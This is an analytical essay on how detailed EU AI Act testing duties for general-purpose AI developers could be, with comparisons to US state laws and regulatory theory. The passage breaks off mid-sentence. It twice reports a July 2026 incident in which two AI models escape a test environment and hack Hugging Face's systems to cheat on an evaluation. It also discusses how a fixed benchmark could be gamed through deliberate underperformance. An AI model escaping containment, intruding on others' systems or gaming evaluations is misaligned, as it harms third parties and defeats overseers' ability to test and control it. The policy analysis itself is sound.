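# The technical feasibility of detailed legal requirements for general-purpose AI developers

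## What the law asks of general-purpose AI developers today

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since 2025, a handful of laws have required the companies that develop such models ("providers" in EU law) to test them, document them and limit the risks they find. The most extensive is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets goals for developers and mostly leaves the method to them. For example, a developer must evaluate its most capable models, but the Act doesn't specify which tests to run, how to run them or what score counts as a failure.

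Lawyers, policy researchers and people who test AI models disagree about whether legislators could supply that detail now or whether methods for measuring AI are still too immature to support it. Judging the dispute first requires knowing how much detail the law already contains.

The Act requires a general-purpose model to be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", so a chess engine does not qualify, however well it plays. Some general-purpose models also carry systemic risk, which in the Act means large-scale harm that can come from the most capable models because of their reach, or because of foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act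 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. One common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring method. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, while SWE-bench consists of real software bugs for the model to fix. Anyone can compare different models' scores on a benchmark. In red-teaming, which the Act calls "adversarial testing", people or other AI models deliberately attack the model to find inputs that make it behave harmfully. This produces a collection of failures, and how many are found depends a good deal on who the attackers are and how much time they have.

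### The duties in the AI Act

Article 53 covers every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, lists four duties. The developer must keep up-to-date technical documentation, including the training and testing processes and the evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

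Article 53 specifies some duties in more detail than others. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, provides a template for the training summary, so developers know which fields to fill in. An annex lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, but its opening words, in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, require the information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Article 53 also empowers the Commission to lay down "measurement and calculation methodologies" for the documentation, and it singles out the computing resources and energy that a developer used. Legislators therefore provided for binding rules on measurement in the documentation, especially for quantities that engineers already know how to measure.

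Article 55 has no matching clause. It adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, such a developer must:

- evaluate the model under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
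- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures;
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The first of these duties comes closest to prescribing a method because it refers to standardised protocols, but the Act does not identify them. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could give the model a few hundred multiple-choice questions on virology or pay specialists to attack the model for a week. It could also run an uplift study, which compares how well one group of novices does a task with the model and another group does it without. These evaluations differ enormously in cost and may give different answers. Article 55 does not specify which to choose, how many attempts to allow the model,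 whether to switch off its safeguards first, or what result should stop a release.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, read the article the same way. They argue that the Act makes evaluation a legal obligation "without stabilizing its technical meaning", which leaves developers to define it while evaluators still disagree about good practice. They think the drafters left the method open deliberately, because techniques change quickly and a fixed method would soon be obsolete. This is a reasonable inference from the wording, but the wording alone can't establish the drafters' intent.

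Article 55 requires developers to test their most capable models but contains no instructions for isolating a model during testing. An incident in July 2026 exposed this gap. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through a flaw in third-party software and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes the incident as the first documented case of its kind.

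Developers can show that they comply in three ways. They can follow a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a developer that follows one complies with the obligations the standard covers, but no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. Until one does, developers can rely on a code of practice. A developer that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

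### The Code of Practice

With no standard available, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 contains most of the technical detail. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53 and cover all developers. The third, on safety and security, is much longer, corresponds to Article 55 and covers only models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

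Appendix 3 of that chapter deals with the quality of tests. Signatories promise evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, three terms from experimental science.

Internal validity means that the result is correct about the test itself. A benchmark lacks it if the answers leaked into the model's training data, or if a bug in the scoring program marks right answers wrong. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test. A result can be correct about the test but lack external validity if, for example, a model refuses every dangerous request in a laboratory but complies once a customer has connected it to other software. Reproducibility means that another team, with the same inputs, code and conditions, gets a consistent result. Under the appendix, signatories should also draw out the model's full ability (known as elicitation), give their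 test teams adequate resources and, with some exceptions, bring in independent outside evaluators.

This goes well beyond Article 55. An inspector can use Appendix 3 to ask a developer how it checked for leaked answers, or whether anyone has rerun the test. But these requirements still describe qualities that a good test should have, and the developer chooses the test. The Code sets no numerical limit on how far two runs may differ for a result to count as reproducible, and gives no procedure for proving that a laboratory result holds in the outside world. Each signatory also defines its own threshold for unacceptable risk, in a safety framework that it submits to the AI Office.

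The Code also has limited legal weight. It is Europe's most detailed text on how to test a model, but it commits only the developers that signed it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) points out that a developer may cite the Code as evidence of compliance but gains no legal presumption of compliance from it, since the Act reserves that for harmonised standards. In 2026 the EU also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which would have extended it to companies that never signed.

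### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a company solely for refusing to answer an information request (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027 (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*).

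The European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment, until technical standards were ready. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cite the late standards as one cause of an unexpectedly heavy burden on companies with these systems. The Commission's proposal did not change the powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, so developers of these models must meet their duties without the standards the Act refers to.

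The rules on access to models are far more specific than the rules on testing. In spring 2026 the Commission consulted on a draft regulation, summarised by the law firm CMS, under which it could demand access through application programming interfaces (which let other software use a model), as well as to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission adopted the final version on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

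The adopted text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), keeps all four kinds of access. Officials may also ask to inspect and modify the state of the system while they interact with the model, and may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can set minimum standards for latency and throughput, so that a developer can't nominally comply by providing a connection too slow to run a test. They can also require the developer to switch off logging of their activity. The stated purpose of this is to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions could, for example, train the next version of its model on them.

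The regulation also covers the outside experts whom the Commission may appoint to run tests. The Commission must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months when it judges their independence. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, based on a prima facie finding of infringement.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, each demand for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. But the regulation specifies the method for the Commission's own tests no more closely than Article 55 specifies the method for the developer's. Access only has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Lawmakers could evidently write detailed technical rules about access, where the rule concerns a connection, a file or a contract that either exists or doesn't.

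The first formal step came on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent information requests to developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office, so the account is first-hand and comes from the developers' side. In Mätzler's reading, the AI Office now expects companies to have worked out whether their models carry systemic risk, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to do what its chapters set out.

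Few people are available to assess the answers. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan put the number of staff in the unit that evaluates models at 36. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare reported that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. By October, the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

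Staffing affects how the law should be drafted. Under an open-ended duty, each developer may use its own method, and officials have to judge each one on its merits. Officials could check a fixed procedure more quickly, but someone would first have to write it and then keep it current. For scientific help, the AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, whose tasks include supporting model testing.

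### Outside the European Union

Elsewhere, binding duties to test are rare. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and coded the 136 provisions on evaluation or verification that they found up to 30 July 2026. These provisions came from sixteen of the jurisdictions, and six were in binding law. Four of those six require an evaluation, and only two, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model.

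The other provisions consist of guidance, strategies and bills. Of the 136 provisions, 90 allow or require self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Schwab and colleagues also recorded what kind of test each provision mentions. Safety testing appears 21 times. Uplift testing, which measures what a model adds to what a person could already do, appears twice, once in the EU's Code of Practice and once in a British document on how the government's AI Security Institute works. In the great majority of cases, the text mentions a type of test without specifying the benchmark, the threshold or the condition for failure.

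The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions to cover a wide range, so the proportions aren't estimates for the whole world. The sample also excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Each section of a legal text became one record, so a long guideline counts for more than a short statute. The blanks are a more reliable finding than the totals because they recur in countries with very different legal traditions. They also recur in voluntary guidance, where a government could experiment with detail at little risk.

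South Korea's place on the list of two is uncertain. According to the same paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, which contradicts the count in the paper's body. The wording of Article 30, on verifying and certifying AI safety, may explain the discrepancy. In the Act as the Korean parliament passed it, companies that offer "high-impact" AI must make an effort to obtain certification beforehand. This could be read as a binding duty to seek certification or as hardly a duty to test at all, but either way it does not specify a testing method. The Act does require developers to assess and manage risks, but Schwab and colleagues found no reference in it to catastrophic risks such as biological weapons.

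The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and binding duties come from the states. The federal standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools. El Filali and Bedar observe that the framework does not define what would be sufficient.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, which thresholds they use and how they involve outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not prescribe any test, but it requires these developers to follow their own published frameworks,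 so the state can enforce methods that the companies chose themselves. A company that describes its tests in detail therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vaguer framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments she negotiated, it follows much the same model as California's law, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, against California's usual 15 days. The bill that the legislature originally passed in June 2025 went further on method in one respect, as it would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for third parties to replicate them. The choice of test would still have been entirely up to the developer, but outsiders would have had the means to check the results.

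## What makes a requirement prescriptive

A requirement is prescriptive to the extent that it is a rule, which specifies what people must or may not do, rather than a principle, which states a goal and leaves people to decide what it requires. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, so drivers can tell in advance whether they are breaking it. A duty to "drive at a reasonable speed" has the same purpose, but it is a principle, so drivers have to decide what it requires on a wet road or outside a school.

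*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and treats rules and principles as the two ends of a scale. It places individual requirements on the scale rather than whole laws, since one law can be strict about some things and loose about others. The AI Act, for example, is strict about the format of training summaries and loose about tests.

### Who works out the content, and when

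Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explained the economic difference between the two by timing. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule before anyone acts. With a principle, which Kaplow calls a "standard", an official or judge works it out afterwards, when deciding whether somebody's conduct was good enough. (Kaplow's standards have nothing to do with technical standards.)

Rules typically take more effort to create than principles, but principles take more effort to use, because people have to work out what the law requires before they act, and the adjudicator has to work it out again. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

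Anyone who wants to prescribe a test for dangerous biological knowledge must first find out which questions separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. Someone has to pay for that research before any developer runs the test. Under a principle, each developer does its own research, and the regulator repeats some of it to judge the result. A rule is therefore more cost-effective the more often people use it. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, which counts against paying for detail up front, although they have to test every new model. How long the rule lasts also matters, because if a benchmark is obsolete within a year, lawmakers have to pay for the research again.

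*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how precise a law is from when its content is decided. A ban on training any model with more than a set amount of computation would be a rule, but a crude one. A judge applying a vague principle can draw very fine distinctions between developers' conduct, but only after they have acted. A detailed testing rule must draw fine distinctions before anyone has run the test, so its drafters need to know a great deal.

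### One duty at five levels of detail

The table states one testing duty at five levels of detail. Each level adds to the one above it. VirusLab is an imaginary benchmark, and its numbers are arbitrary.

| Level | The duty | Who decides the content | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models should be safe. | The developer, and later the official or judge who reviews its choices | Whether the developer's conduct as a whole was good enough |
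| 2 | Before release, the developer must find out whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. | Lawmakers choose the risk, and the developer chooses how to investigate it | Whether the developer investigated this risk, and whether its conclusion is convincing |
| 3 | The investigation must include evaluations and adversarial testing by outside specialists, and the developer must record the results. | Lawmakers choose the kind of evidence, and the developer designs the tests | Whether the test reports and the specialists' contracts exist, and whether the tests were good enough |
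| 4 | One evaluation must be a benchmark on laboratory work with viruses. The developer must switch off the model's safeguards, allow several attempts per question and set a pass mark in advance. | A regulator or standards body chooses the method, and the developer chooses the questions and the pass mark | Whether the logs show repeated attempts without safeguards, and whether the pass mark is older than the results |
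| 5 | The benchmark must be VirusLab version 2, with the prompt in the annex, 500 questions and ten attempts at each. The developer may not release a model that gets more than 60% of its answers right. | Whoever wrote the annex | Whether the model scores 60% or less when the inspector reruns the test |

Article 55 of the AI Act is at about level 3, and the Code of Practice goes somewhat further.

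An inspector needs less judgement at each step down the table. To challenge a developer at level 1, an inspector has to know roughly as much as the developer about biological risk and how to test for it. At level 5, the inspector needs access to the model, a copy of the annex and enough computing time to collect 5,000 answers.

The drawback is that any mistakes in the annex apply to every developer. A developer could not release a model that scored 61%, even if its safeguards reliably blocked every dangerous request, but it could release one that scored 59%, even if that model was excellent at planning experiments that VirusLab doesn't cover. In legal terms, the rule would be both over-inclusive, because it catches harmless cases, and under-inclusive, because it misses harmful ones. The developer of the dangerous model would have complied with the law, and the fault would lie with the annex's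 drafters. At level 1, the developer would have had to think about the missing experiments itself.

A fixed test also makes cheating easier. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of how companies can game rules. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test and to limit their emissions properly only during the test. The software could recognise the test because it followed a known procedure. A developer could similarly train a model to do badly on VirusLab's 500 questions while leaving the rest of its knowledge of viruses intact.

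The case is weaker evidence against detailed rules than it first appears. The law already prohibited this kind of software, so Volkswagen broke a rule rather than exploiting a loophole. The EU has since added emissions tests on the open road, where conditions vary, and kept the numerical limits. A regulator could likewise keep VirusLab's questions secret or change them for each model. Developers would then know less about what they had to pass, so the rule would lose some of the certainty that makes rules attractive.

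### Duties to plan

Some laws require a company to write a plan for managing a risk, and often to follow the plan and keep records, without specifying a test or a result. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) named this approach and distinguished it from two others by the stage at which the law intervenes. Technology-based regulation specifies the equipment or steps a company must use when it acts, and performance-based regulation specifies the result it must achieve. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, when the company plans. The VirusLab rule is both technology-based and performance-based, because it prescribes the steps of the test and the score that the model may not exceed.

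Schuett and colleagues list "management-based" among other names for principle-based regulation, but note that scholars disagree about whether the names mean the same thing. It is better to treat management-based regulation separately, because a duty to plan can be either vague or highly prescriptive. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to show "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less of them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on chemical accidents are much more specific. For each hazardous process, a firm must write instructions that cover eight matters, including start-up, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections, and it must retrain its staff at least every three years. The agency requires written steps for shutting down a plant but leaves the firm to decide what they are.

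California's SB 53 is management-based in this sense because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The part of the Code of Practice under which signatories submit frameworks with risk thresholds they set themselves is also management-based. Both could specify in far more detail what a framework must contain without prescribing any test.

According to Coglianese and Lazer, the approach is most useful when the government can't cheaply measure the harm or a good proxy for it, which rules out performance limits, and when firms differ so much, or change their technology so often, that no single method suits them all. General-purpose AI seems to meet both conditions. The worst harms are rare or have never happened, so nobody can measure them the way they measure emissions from a chimney. The leading developers probably resemble each other more than fish processors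 do, but their technology changes very quickly.

Food safety is the best-documented example. Inspectors in American meat plants used to look at carcasses and smell them, a method known as "poke and sniff", which can't detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture therefore told meat and poultry processors to analyse their own hazards. Each plant has to identify the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it and record what it does when a measurement exceeds the limit. The department also set numerical performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

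Compliance was poor. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. Government inspectors were in the plants continuously, but they could only judge whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

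The meat nevertheless seems to have become safer. The department found 10 to 60% less *Salmonella* than before, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such before-and-after figures don't control for other causes, and the *Salmonella* limits may explain part of the drop. Still, safety can apparently improve even when planning duties are badly enforced.

Coglianese and Lazer also use a simple model to show when a duty to plan is enough. In the model, *C* is a firm's cost of planning and *M* is its gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan loses money. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so beforehand it must rely on the expected value, E(*M*).

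- If E(*M*) is greater than *C* and *M* turns out to be positive, the firm plans and acts without any law.
- If E(*M*) is less than *C* but *M* would be positive, the law only has to make the firm plan. The firm will then carry out the plan because it pays.
- If *M* is negative, the law also has to make the firm carry out the plan.

The Massachusetts law relies on the middle case. It requires firms to plan but not to follow their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least part of their plans. Safety measures for AI will often fall under the last case, because a delayed release costs the developer money while the public gets most of the benefit.

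However, a firm that expects to be held to its plan has less reason to look for problems that are expensive to fix, and more reason to leave out those it finds. Californian developers face the same incentive under SB 53. A law that specifies what the plan must cover weakens this incentive, because omissions are easier to spot.

### How specific should a testing duty be?

Schuett and colleagues offer a framework for choosing a point on the scale. Their first four questions set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be:

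- How well do experts understand the risk? If they understand it poorly, a specific rule may target the wrong thing.
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce the risk? Signs that it is include established best practices and similar conditions across companies.
- How important is legal certainty? Companies invest more readily if they know what the law requires, which usually favours detail.
- How well do companies' incentives match the aim of the law? If they match badly, lawmakers should either specify the behaviour or supervise companies closely.

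Biosafety levels are a case where the first two questions have favourable answers. An American government manual sorts work with biological agents into levels and lists containment measures for each, down to the position of the hand-washing sinks. This works because scientists know a good deal about how particular microbes infect people, so they can match the measures to the hazard. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on this scheme. But an AI developer has to find out what a new model can do before assigning it a level, and that depends on evaluations whose methods are disputed. Once a model has a level, detailed rules on how to contain it would be easier to write.

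The other four questions determine whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. Schuett and colleagues ask how much expertise and information each body has, how often the requirement will need updating and how hard that is, whether the body's incentives fit the aim of the law, and whether the bodies above can oversee it. Requirements normally become more detailed from legislature to regulator to standards body. But a regulator might hesitate to delegate to a standards body that the industry dominates, particularly if the regulator could not take the task back.

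They applied the questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. They rated duties to report information about models as "quite specific", partly because regulators know what to ask for and partly because companies have reasons to withhold it. They put security measures in the middle of the scale. For evaluations and red-teaming, they recommended abstract requirements for now in legislation, regulation and even voluntary standards.

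One reason they gave was that testing was "currently more art than science", without established best practices, so a specific method could soon be obsolete. Another was that companies had the best staff and knew which techniques brought out their own models' full abilities, since those techniques can differ greatly between models. In their view, the law might at most specify which types of capability to test, require independent third parties to take part and require the results to inform release decisions. This is close to level 3 in the table, so the AI Act is roughly as specific as they advised. A European standard at level 5 would go against their advice.

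Schuett and colleagues apply only part of their framework to evaluations. They count companies' divergent incentives as a reason for more detailed reporting duties, but their discussion of evaluations considers neither incentives nor legal certainty, even though a developer has at least as much reason to choose an easy test as to withhold information. Including these factors might not have changed the conclusion, because a regulator can't prescribe a good test if nobody has one. But it would have strengthened the case for detailed requirements on how developers run and record the tests they choose. Schuett and colleagues call the framework "a rather coarse tool" and say they are substantially uncertain about where many of the practices belong.

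Some expect rules for AI developers to become more specific as best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed requirements meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. Regulators could write these because they started from a far stronger position than AI regulators: the US military had developed the technology, and the government initially knew more about it than the industry did. The requirements still did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and many people also considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles.

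### The assumptions behind the advice

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on seven assumptions:

- A: the risks of the most advanced AI are poorly understood and change quickly;
- B: many safety practices are still at an early stage;
- C: developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- D: developers' incentives do not match the public interest;
- E: regulators have limited expertise and information;
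- F: regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- G: developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

According to the paper, a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if one or more of these turned out to be wrong. This is true of all of them except D. If D were wrong and developers' incentives did match the public interest, the state could safely leave developers more freedom, which would favour principles. The paper acknowledges that a mismatch can favour either approach, since companies may abuse a vague duty or comply only superficially with a detailed one.

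For testing duties, the most important assumption is that safety practices are at an early stage (B). Governments can hire experts and demand information, but they can't prescribe a reliable method before anyone has developed one.

Two years later, some of the assumptions are better supported than others. The risks still seem to be changing quickly (A), as the escape of two OpenAI models from their test environment in July 2026 suggests. Safety practices are still immature (B) for choosing tests and setting pass marks, but this assumption is weaker for the routine parts of testing. The Code of Practice already commits its signatories to reproducible tests, so a rule requiring developers to keep the prompts, settings and logs would hardly be premature.

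The claim that developers are best placed to innovate (C) is more convincing for safeguards than for tests. Schuett and colleagues point out that OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. They also note that companies can give their own researchers unrestricted access to models. But university researchers created the tests MMLU and SWE-bench, and much of test design doesn't require access to a model's internals.

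Developers' incentives (D) probably still diverge from the public interest, because competition gives them a reason to release models quickly. It is fair to assume that the largest developers can cope with uncertainty (G), but less fair to assume this of the small ones that Article 53 covers. Uncertainty is therefore a weaker argument for detail in Article 55 than in Article 53.

The assumption about regulators' limits (E) now holds only in part. The European Commission's new powers of access give its officials the legal means to get information, but they are still short of staff.

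That shortage also bears on whether regulators are better at assessing practices than at writing rules (F). Schuett and colleagues consider assessment "significantly easier" and suggest that officials can ask independent experts for help. The American meat inspectors give reason to doubt this, since they could not judge the plans that companies had written. Coglianese and Lazer suspect the problem is general, and that a government that finds it hard to set technical or performance standards may also find it hard to recognise good management. Schuett and colleagues' advice depends on close oversight, so a regulator that can't yet assess a developer's tests would gain little from the discretion that a principle gives it. Such a regulator may do better with a few simple rules that its staff can check, even if they cover only part of the risk.

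## What "technically feasible" means, and the argument from immature measurement

A rule that officials can easily check may still do nothing about the danger lawmakers had in mind. When people call a legal requirement "technically feasible", they may mean any of four things:

- performable: the developer can carry out the act with existing technology;
- checkable: an outsider can find out whether the developer did it properly;
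- relevant: the result bears on the risk that the law names;
- proportionate: the cost is reasonable for what the public gains.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four ways of regulating AI in the United States, which would require developers to disclose information to the public, register their models, obtain a licence or submit to audits. It defines a proposal as technically feasible if engineers agree on a way to implement it, and institutionally feasible if the government has the capacity to write and enforce the rules. It discusses relevance separately, as "regulatory mismatch", which occurs when a rule is unlikely to reduce the harm it targets.

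### Can the developer do it?

Guha and colleagues describe three technical obstacles. First, the technology may not exist. Second, engineers may interpret the goal differently. Fairness, for example, has several mathematical definitions that a system can't always satisfy at once. Third, the available methods may serve one goal at the expense of another. A duty to explain every prediction an AI system makes faces all three obstacles, because existing methods work poorly on the most advanced systems, researchers disagree about what counts as a good explanation, and some methods make the predictions less accurate.

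Some critics think the AI Act already contains duties that nobody can perform. In 2024, Bill Marino, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave two examples from the rules for high-risk systems. People overseeing such a system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but researchers had no agreed definition of explainability and no tools that worked for large language models. The system must also withstand attackers who try to change its behaviour, but a decade of research had not produced a reliable defence against inputs designed to cause errors. Marino urged standards bodies not to set requirements that even the best researchers don't yet know how to meet.

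This is a serious objection to a law that demands complete success. It is weaker against wording like Article 55's, which requires "an adequate level" of cybersecurity, because a developer can achieve that without stopping every attack. But somebody then has to decide what level is adequate, so the main difficulty becomes checking whether a developer has met the requirement, rather than meeting it.

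The EU has also imposed a duty for which no complete solution exists. Article 50 of the Act requires companies whose AI systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it, as far as this is technically feasible. Guha and colleagues noted in 2024 that experts disputed whether anyone could do this reliably, especially for text. When the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* on 20 July 2026, it had still not identified any single technique that met the Act's standard, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, so companies have to combine several, such as metadata and watermarks.

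The law firm Covington reported that the draft guidelines defined "technically feasible" as what companies can implement with currently available technology and methods. Under this definition, companies must do the best they can with imperfect tools. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

### Can anyone else check it?

Checking that a document exists is much easier than checking that it is accurate, and even an obvious violation may go unpunished. Guha and colleagues cite the American rule that sponsors of clinical trials must record their results in a federal database. Penalties for late reporting can reach thousands of dollars a day, yet almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the rule, and officials avoided punishing anyone.

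Judging quality is even harder. The article also cites an experiment in which health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to record a major violation.

New York City required companies that use AI in hiring to have it audited for bias, but did not at first specify what an audit had to contain. It delayed enforcement twice because it received so many comments and requests for clarification. The final rule of April 2023 specified the calculations, including an "impact ratio", which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. Disputes about other requirements continued, but the added detail made the duty easier to check. Guha and colleagues also cite research from Belgium in which rules-based financial audits had fewer errors and more independent auditors. Making a duty easier to check is therefore often a reason to add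 detail, but a company may pass the prescribed calculation with software that is biased in some other way.

Checking AI models also depends on access. Marino points out that a firm building on a closed model can't verify what the developer says about it. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes verification without direct access as an open research problem. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that could let a developer prove that a model reaches a certain accuracy without revealing the model. The Commission has had less need of such methods since August 2026 because it can demand access to the model itself, but other companies and the public can't.

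### Does the result bear on the risk?

Suppose a law required every developer to publish its model's scores on the twenty most popular benchmarks. The duty would be performable, since developers could comply within days, and checkable, since anyone with access to the model could rerun the tests. But it would be irrelevant to loss of control, one of the systemic risks that the Commission names, because the scores would reveal almost nothing about that risk. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own. The analysis counted benchmark questions, and developers also use other kinds of test, so it doesn't prove that nobody can test for loss of control.

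The AI Act's computation threshold raises a milder form of the same doubt. Developers can estimate how much computation they used, but CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, reports concerns that the amount may not be a sufficient, or even necessary, criterion for estimating risk.

A duty can also be irrelevant because it contains too little detail. Guha and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to data to protect individuals. Two numerical settings determine how strong the protection is, and at high values there is practically none. If a law required differential privacy without limiting these settings, a company could comply by choosing values that protect practically nobody.

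Relevance is particularly hard to establish for a licence, because the regulator has to decide in advance what a safe model looks like. Car regulators can use crash tests that imitate common accidents. A general-purpose model has no standard use to imitate, and its developer may change it soon after the regulator approves it. The United States is not currently considering mandatory licensing. According to a 2026 paper from the Hoover Institution, a June executive order invited developers to share models voluntarily with federal evaluators and included a provision that the order must not be read as authority for mandatory licensing.

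*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) goes further, arguing that even a robust, standardised test of the model alone could not adequately reveal concrete harms, because these depend on who uses the model and for what. This argument is convincing for discrimination in hiring, which happens only when an employer uses the model to choose candidates. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because much of the danger lies in what the model could do for anyone who gets hold of it.

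The answer can change as models improve. Guha and colleagues doubted that restricting language models would do much against biological weapons, partly because Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as chatbots had given students in a 2023 study. The comparison was reasonable, but a regulator would have to repeat it with current models.

### Is it worth the cost?

EU law has a formal test for cost, the principle of proportionality, which binds the Commission when it demands something of a company. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) works out what the principle would mean for testing AI models. Half of the paper's 22 authors work for the AI Office or the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They wrote in a personal capacity, and the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) says the paper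 doesn't represent the AI Office's views. Still, it is a good indication of how some of the office's scientists think about the problem.

The principle has three steps:

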